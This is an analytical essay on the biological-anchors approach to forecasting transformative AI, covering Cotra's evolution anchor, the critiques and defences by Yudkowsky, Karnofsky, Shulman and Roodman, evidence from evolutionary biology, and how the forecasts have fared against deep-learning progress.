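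Other natural quantities are useless as guides. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of the dispute on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an imaginary Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that people will do so once they build ships the size of the Moon. The scientist extrapolates the growth of ships, fudges a little, and arrives at 2052, the same year as Cotra's median. Ship size can't predict when space travel will arrive because building bigger ships doesn't bring it any closer. The question for AI is whether computation is more like engine power or ship size.

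### Karnofsky's reply

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky wrote that he would be interested in a forecast based on watts if AI got systematically better as its useful power consumption rose, if it began to show insect-like abilities at around insect-like power, and if there were no better measure. He thought computation had properties like these. The claim that AI shows insect-like abilities at around insect-like levels of computation is the hardest to check. Cotra had compared DeepMind's StarCraft program to a honeybee, which uses about as much computation, and judged them about equally impressive. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer asked what they were supposed to be impressive at, since the two do such different things.

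The evolutionary ceiling doesn't require people's methods to resemble evolution's. Karnofsky argued that people can use computation "at least as intelligently as evolution did". If so, they will need no more of it than evolution used. He thought it perfectly reasonable to reject 1e43 as a median, but not to dismiss it as completely irrelevant.

A reader argued that research and evolution follow such different paths that the compute used by one is no guide to the compute needed by the other. The same reader thought Yudkowsky would probably accept a full simulation of evolution as an upper bound, but one too large, and too uncertain in its level of detail, to matter for timelines. The reply was that Cotra used evolution mainly as an upper bound, that even with this bound her model gave about a 50 percent chance of transformative AI this century, and that the difference between the two processes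 does not conclusively refute the guess that research will need no more compute than evolution did. This reply answers the charge of irrelevance well, but not the charge of looseness, because a 50 percent chance by 2100 is little help to anyone asking about 2040.

Karnofsky also defended the record of biological forecasts. He thought Platt's law fitted past predictions less well than Yudkowsky suggested. Matthew Barnett, one of his readers, fitted a trend line to the data and agreed, although the law fitted better when he left out predictions later than 2100. Karnofsky added that if transformative AI arrived around 2060, his median estimate at the time, a 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 would look impressive next to the usual view that AI was nowhere close.

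### Can a ceiling also be a predictable overestimate?

A biological estimate is a soft upper bound if the first successful method will probably use less computation than it, say with 90 percent probability. It is a central estimate if the method is equally likely to use more or less. The same number can't be both for the same person, and anyone who treats a good soft upper bound as a median will predictably overestimate the computation needed.

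Yudkowsky encountered this distinction while writing his dialogue. The Open Philanthropy character asks whether Cotra's calculation at least provides a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky replies that it does only if her method would work at all, which he doubts. He mostly expected a network like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, even if someone scaled it up to Cotra's estimate of human size.

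The character then points out that Yudkowsky has also called the forecast predictably too high. Yudkowsky can justify that if Cotra's route would probably work and people will first find one that needs less compute, but then her estimate is a soft upper bound. If her route might fail, AGI could take more compute than she estimates, and he can't call her forecast predictably too high. Yudkowsky concedes "some justice" in this. He answers that the biological method provides very little information about when AGI will arrive, and that, separately, his own model of AI implies that Cotra's dates are too late.

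This is consistent, but it doesn't help his case against the evolution figure, which he says he threw out at the time as "ridiculously huge". Calling an estimate far too high means accepting it as an upper bound. His doubts about GPT-3's architecture don't apply to the figure either, since natural selection has produced human intelligence at least once. He even suggests that in 1960, for someone with an unlimited computer, the quick route to AGI that needed the least computation might have been an evolutionary tournament between programs, using 1e43 operations. Gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small corrections to its parameters, had since reduced the computation needed by ten orders of magnitude, and he expected it to keep falling towards the amount used by one brain. He offered this only as a way for people who insist on biological anchors to make a smaller mistake,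 but it still puts the evolution figure at the top of a range.

His criticism is a bigger problem for Cotra's dates. In passages that Karnofsky quotes, she says that by the time one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody may well have taken it or a cheaper one, which would make her probabilities too low. She thought other simplifications pushed the other way, so she treated the result as a rough central estimate. She expected the model to overstate the chances in the near term, when data or testing could hold developers up, and to understate them around 2075, because by then developers would probably have found an entirely different path. If Yudkowsky is right that new methods arrive sooner than that, her median is too late, though the ceiling is unaffected.

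### Shulman on hardware and ideas

In the top-voted comment on Yudkowsky's post, Carl Shulman defended forecasts based on computing power. He argued that the computation available for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude while human labour had grown by only a few, and that on plausible ways of dividing the credit, hardware accounted for more of the progress. Extra hardware also helps indirectly, because it lets researchers run more experiments and develop algorithms that work best at large scale. Shulman wanted forecasters to use computation, labour and time together, and to give computation "pride of place".

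He accepted that software contributes as well, and that if computation and labour had grown in perfect step, no one could tell from the historical record which mattered more. He therefore relied on evidence that separates them, such as running old and new chess programs on old and new computers. Christiano had found that modern algorithms would have let someone win the 1995 computer chess championship for about a fiftieth of what the winner spent on computation, and modern hardware for much less than a thousandth. Algorithms matter more if the aim is to play as well as the programs of 2015, because the old algorithms can't reach that level on any realistic amount of hardware.

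Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether scaling up chatbots like Eliza, a simple program from the 1960s, could ever make them competitive with GPT-3. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm has a range within which more computation improves it, and that new algorithms mainly extend that range. If so, hardware growth could account for most of the improvement, even though the improvement would have stopped without new algorithms.

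Kosoy saw that this could justify treating biological figures as upper bounds. If researchers quickly find the best algorithm for whatever hardware they have, they will match biology once they have as much computation as biology used, or sooner if biology's algorithm was poor. She added the condition that researchers can discover any algorithm that evolution can, and she doubted that one smooth relation between computation and performance would hold across very different algorithms.

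Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, thought software might change the hardware needed for AGI by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and much less predictably than hardware improves. That would ruin a forecast of the date, but the evolutionary upper bound would still hold, because new ideas can reduce but not increase the compute needed by the most efficient known method.

### Roodman's two levels

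Cotra treats evolution and a human lifetime as rival guesses about how much compute training will take. David Roodman, who reviewed her draft in April 2020, preferred to combine them in one model with two levels. At the lower level, a network adjusts its parameters during a single training run, as an animal learns while it grows up. At the upper level, researchers search through designs, as evolution did. Each complete training run is one step in that search, so the total compute is roughly the number of designs tried multiplied by the compute needed to try one.

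Cotra's own figures suggest that engineers might need far less compute than evolution used. Her estimate for evolution, 1e41 FLOP, is enough for 1e13 training runs at 1e28 FLOP each, the median of her lifetime anchor. Researchers who tried a million designs at full size, to take an illustrative number, would use 1e34 FLOP, one ten-millionth of evolution's total. They can also try out many ideas on small models first. Cotra's forecast also makes a mismatched comparison between the compute used in evolution's whole search and the largest single training run that anyone could afford, since researchers can spread a search over many runs and many years.

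Roodman also objected to averaging anchors that contradict one another. Since all of them estimate the same quantity, he argued, one should multiply their probability distributions together and rescale the result. For two normal distributions with means m₁ and m₂ and variances v₁ and v₂, this gives a combined mean of

(m₁/v₁ + m₂/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

If a lifetime estimate of 1e28 FLOP and an evolution estimate of 1e41 are equally uncertain on a logarithmic scale, averaging their distributions keeps a peak at each figure. Multiplying them produces a single peak at about 3e34, which may be unlikely under both of the original distributions.

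Readers of the review replied that this would be correct if the anchors were separate measurements of one thing, but Cotra meant them as competing hypotheses. The first transformative AI can't be both a short-horizon network and a long-horizon one, so it makes sense to give each a probability and average. They were right about the mathematics, but averaging skews the result when one of the hypotheses is really an upper bound. Cotra could have divided the evolution figure by her best guess at how much more efficient engineers would be, but she didn't, so it moves the average towards later dates, though not by much because its weight is only 10 percent.

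### What could break the ceiling

The difference between evolution and engineering would invalidate the ceiling only if engineers could not fall back on evolution's method. Kosoy's condition allows for this possibility, as does Jennifer Lin's objection about the range of brain designs. If the designs that lead to intelligence lie outside the range researchers can search, a search using 1e41 FLOP might fail. Simulating an environment and repeating a lucky history could also take enough computation to push the true ceiling above Cotra's figure. These problems are more serious for the bound than anything Yudkowsky says about evolution, though his general warning to Moravec, that nobody knows what a given amount of computation will produce, applies to them too.

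An upper limit on the computation needed also sets a latest date for AI only if somebody pays for the computation and nothing else is missing. Karnofsky agreed that a lack of training data and suitable environments could delay transformative AI after the hardware was affordable. He expected strong incentives and several decades of work to remove such obstacles, but this is a judgement about what people will do, and neuron counts cannot support it.

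Even a sound upper bound adds little for someone as confident in researchers as Yudkowsky, who already believed that there were methods needing less compute than evolution. Shulman and Bostrom had themselves written that too much optimism makes the evolutionary argument superfluous. Yudkowsky disagreed with Cotra about how soon people would find these methods, and knowing how much compute evolution used can't settle that.

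## How the conclusions have fared against deep learning

Shulman and Bostrom published their paper in 2012, just as deep learning, the training of large many-layered neural networks on data, was starting to take over AI research. They argued that engineers could probably build human-level AI if intelligence was not hard to evolve. AI has since come much closer to that level. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

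No system yet meets Shulman and Bostrom's definition, which requires matching people in virtually all domains. Still, their conclusion that engineers can build one looks much more plausible than it did in 2012. It is less clear that progress in deep learning supports their reasons for that conclusion.

### Today's training runs and the bound

Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest it knows of, at about 5e26 FLOP. OpenAI has probably used more since. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly 1e27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra. The worms in Cotra's estimate perform 1e25 FLOP/s, so GPT-6 Astra's figure equals nearly 100 seconds of evolution. The evolution anchor of 1e41 FLOP is fourteen orders of magnitude larger.

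Cotra's anchors assume 2020 algorithms, so algorithmic progress since then narrows the gap somewhat. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, 1e27 FLOP now is equivalent to about 7e29 FLOP in 2020. That is above the median of her lifetime anchor (1e28), about one order of magnitude below her short-horizon anchor (1e31), and still eleven orders below the evolution anchor. If human-level AI arrives at anything like today's scale, the bound will have been correct but far too loose to help predict the date.

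Shulman and Bostrom's one forecast in years, that a century of hardware growth would not be enough for a brute-force rerun of evolution, still holds, but by a smaller margin. The largest AI data centre Epoch AI knows of, built by Amazon for Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips. An H100 performs about 1e15 FLOP/s in low-precision arithmetic, so the site can perform about 7e20. At the growth rate assumed in 2012, the K computer's successor would now reach only about 1e18. The difference comes partly from spending, since this site cost $35 billion, and partly from the lower precision. If computing power grew from 7e20 at the rate assumed in 2012, it would reach 1e34 FLOP/s, enough for the least demanding version of the rerun, in about 2114. The version with simple neurons would become possible in about 2134.

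They also guessed that engineers might need 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude less computation than evolution used. A training run of 1e27 FLOP uses 17 orders of magnitude less than their simple-neuron total of 3e44, which is within that range. But their guess was about a more efficient version of evolution, and AI developers made their progress with a different method.

### Gradient descent and human text

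An evolutionary algorithm measures only how well each candidate performs overall, whereas gradient descent calculates which small change to each parameter in a network would reduce the network's error. In a 2023 interview, Shulman pointed out that a network also has the advantage of keeping what it has learned from one training step to the next, while an animal passes on little more than its DNA, so its offspring must start learning again.

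Developers also start with a product of evolution, because they first train a language model to predict text written mostly by people. The text contains concepts and methods that took many generations to work out, and the model doesn't have to discover them for itself. The 1e27 FLOP figure therefore leaves out the computation that nature and human culture used to produce the training data. Forecasters can ignore that computation because engineers already have the text, but leaving it out makes today's training runs poor evidence about how much computation it takes to find intelligence from scratch.

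Some training needs no human examples. Shulman mentioned AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, and programming exercises that a computer can generate and check. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and the models that practise programming have usually learned from human text first. Nobody has come close to evolving human-level intelligence from a few dozen simulated neurons, so the argument from evolutionary algorithms remains untested, and it matters less because deep learning works much better.

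The argument from problem difficulty infers that intelligence is easy to engineer from the premise that it was easy to evolve. The reverse inference, from engineers' success to easy evolution, works only if engineers would have been less likely to succeed had intelligence been hard to evolve. Suppose someone who accepts SSA starts with even odds on whether it was hard to evolve. If they think engineers had a 60 percent chance of getting this far by 2026 in the easy case and 20 percent in the hard case, the odds become three to one in favour of easy. If they think engineers were equally likely to get this far in both cases, because they could train models on human text, the odds don't change.

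How much to update also depends on where the difficulty might lie. Deep learning counts against the idea that workable designs for a mind are astronomically rare, because a few general-purpose designs have acquired a wide range of abilities as developers made them larger. This is only moderate evidence for Non-hard Intelligence, because the people who found those designs were already intelligent and had a working brain to study. Deep learning is no evidence about how hard it was for life or complex cells to arise.

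### Shulman's argument from primate brains

Shulman was less cautious in the 2023 interview than in the 2012 paper. He said that evolution provides "something of an upper bound". He thought it did not matter much whether human intelligence was a freak accident, since octopuses are sophisticated too and engineers don't have to repeat any accident in the origin of cells or brains.

Shulman also had a newer argument about the step from apes to humans. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted the neurons in the brains of many species and found that the human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain. It is more than three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and humans have a longer childhood in which to train it. Shulman compared this to giving an AI model more parameters and more training, which has repeatedly produced new abilities. If scale explains most of the difference between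 humans and chimpanzees, the step did not require a rare new design.

To explain why other animals didn't scale up too, Shulman quantified the 2012 paper's point that an animal likely to die young gains little from learning. A small mammal with an even chance of dying every three months has about one chance in a thousand of surviving for 30 months, so a long childhood would nearly always be wasted. By contrast, an AI developer pays roughly ten times as much for ten times as much training. Shulman applied DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling rule, which describes how much data a model of a given size should learn from, and concluded that a brain the size of ours would ideally get many millions of years of education. He thought language and technology had made learning more valuable for humans, which in turn favoured larger brains.

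This explains why crows and octopuses did not reach human-level intelligence without assuming a hard step in brain design. Luck may still have played a part, because only one surviving lineage has entered the niche where language and technology reward ever more learning, and getting into it may have been improbable. That would matter to someone rerunning evolution, but not to an engineer, who can pay for the extra training directly.

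### Was the last step hard?

Biologists and Earth scientists still disagree about whether the emergence of humans was a hard step. Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists of hard steps, and all eight included the origin of life and *Homo sapiens*. The other popular candidates were oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells and multicellular animals. Of these five, only *Homo sapiens* came after the first neurons, so it is the only one that could directly affect the evolution anchor.

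Mills and colleagues acknowledge that the five candidates fit the hard-steps model quite well. Each seems to have happened only once, and the gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and differ by a factor of only two or three. But they argue that a step can look unique without being improbable, because other lineages that made it may have died out, or the first to make it may have kept others from following. For instance, a small group of amoebas with only three known species acquired photosynthetic structures roughly 100 million years ago, separately from the ancestors of plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody today would recognise their fossils as a second origin.

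Something similar may have happened with human intelligence. Many animals use tools, solve problems and learn from one another, and our ancestors may have driven out close competitors such as the Neanderthals, though this is disputed.

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* reaches the opposite conclusion. Its argument depends on Carter's premise that the time evolution takes is unrelated to the lifetime of stars, which Mills and colleagues reject.

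Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two views. He keeps the hard steps but adds periods when the next step can't happen because the planet is still changing. Photosynthesis, for example, began long before oxygen built up in the atmosphere. If a planet is habitable for a time t, needs n hard steps, and spends a total of Δ in these waiting periods, the expected time of the last step is

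(n × t + Δ) / (n + 1)

In Watson's model, humans appear after 80 percent of a habitable period of 5.7 billion years. With no waiting periods, this gives n = 4, where n is the number of hard steps. With 1.5 billion years of waiting, n falls to about 2.7, so he concludes that there were two or three hard steps.

Watson counts the emergence of humans as a hard step because he sees no fundamental reason that a species capable of technology couldn't have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. That delay is weak evidence of a hard step, because a transition with an average wait of a billion years, which is too easy to count as hard, would still take longer than 500 million years more often than not. Even with an average wait of ten billion years, the transition would have about a 14 percent chance of happening in the 1.5 billion years available on Earth (500 million so far and about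 a billion to come). Allowing for that much luck would raise the evolution anchor by less than a factor of ten. The anchor fails only if the step was many orders of magnitude harder, which Watson's model can't rule out.

Watson accepts that a model with no hard steps can also be defended, and suggests a test. He expects oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life to be very rare on other planets. If astronomers find them, that will count against his model, though a hard step after the first neurons could still exist.

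### Brains that evolved twice

Shulman and Bostrom used crows as evidence that sophisticated brains can evolve more than once. Birds and mammals might both have inherited the important parts of their brains from a common ancestor, which would weaken this evidence. The neuroanatomist Harvey Karten argued for such shared inheritance in 1969, because circuits in a region of the bird brain called the dorsal ventricular ridge resemble circuits in the mammalian neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain. Luis Puelles later disagreed, because the two regions grow from different parts of the embryo.

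In February 2025 two teams published detailed comparisons. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues studied a circuit in which one type of neuron receives signals from the senses, another combines them, and a third sends the result elsewhere. They injected chick embryos at three stages with a chemical that marks newly formed neurons, then compared the order in which the neurons formed with the known order in mice. The receiving neurons form first in the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, but other neurons form before them in mice. The last neurons to form combine the signals in mice, but are not part of the circuit in chicks. The team concluded that the circuits had evolved separately and converged on a similar function.

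*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) compares cell types in chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, which dampen activity, with mice and reptiles, but the excitatory neurons have diverged outside the hippocampal regions. A related study found that chickens, mice and humans also share stretches of DNA that influence how these brain regions develop, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025). Experts still disagree about whether Karten or Puelles was closer to the truth.

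These findings matter to the evolutionary argument because birds and mammals probably did not inherit a finished circuit for complex thought from their common ancestor, which lived about 320 million years ago. A lucky origin for such a circuit is therefore less likely to explain intelligence in both groups. They did inherit neurons, inhibitory cells and some genetic machinery, any of which might have been unlikely to evolve. The experiments examined sensory circuits in chicks, mice and geckos, so they support the claim about crow intelligence only indirectly, and they provide no evidence about the last step to the human level. Octopuses remain the stronger example of independently evolved intelligence, because their brains have a very different structure and their line split from ours much earlier.

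### Why Cotra's dates were too late

Cotra's median date of about 2050 now looks too late. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed her forecast in 2026 and found that the main error was in the growth of effective compute. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of her model in 2023, had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithmic progress, which was about 3-fold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold, accounts for about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

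Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 network called AlexNet halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test. But matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few large gains left. Later research found that algorithmic progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, and advancing the frontier of AI is a hard task.

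A simple calculation shows why growth rates matter more than the choice of anchor. GPT-3, the most advanced model in 2020, took about 1e23 FLOP to train, and Alexander puts the remaining gap at about twelve orders of magnitude. The table shows how long it would take to close that gap at different growth rates, starting with the rate implied by Cotra's trends for the years after 2025.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Years to gain twelve orders of magnitude | Extra years if the target is ten times higher |
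|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 30 | 2.5 |
| 3.6 times | 22 | 1.8 |
| 10.7 times | 12 | 1.0 |

A tenfold change in the target moves the forecast date by one to three years, while going from the slowest growth rate to the fastest moves it by eighteen. Cotra's anchors could therefore be off by several orders of magnitude and still cause less error in the forecast than her growth rates did. The anchors can't be confirmed until somebody builds transformative AI and it is clear how much computation it took.

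Davidson's version added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's newer growth figures into Davidson's model and got 2030. Cotra had originally given only about an 8 percent chance of transformative AI by that year. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040, and in 2026 Alexander thought her median was probably earlier still.

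The evolution anchor contributed almost nothing to the error. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the anchor as 1e45 FLOP, but Cotra's figure is 1e41. This mistake doesn't affect his conclusion.

Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would arrive well before 2050 has held up better than Cotra's median. But Alexander notes that the new paradigm Yudkowsky thought might bring this about has not appeared. Progress has come mostly from more computation and better deep learning algorithms, as Cotra's model assumed.

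Shulman used the evolutionary bound as the top of a range of how much computation AI might require. He said in 2023 that in the 2000s he would have spread his probability fairly evenly over the orders of magnitude between the computation in a tiny fraction of an insect's brain and the computation needed to rerun evolution, after easy savings. He gave 1e25, 1e30 and 1e35 operations as examples of where AI might turn out to be possible. He expected the current expansion of computing to cover about half of the remaining range in roughly ten years, so he put about half of his probability there. He expected progress to slow if the expansion ended without producing advanced AI, because companies can move a large share of the economy's resources into AI only once.
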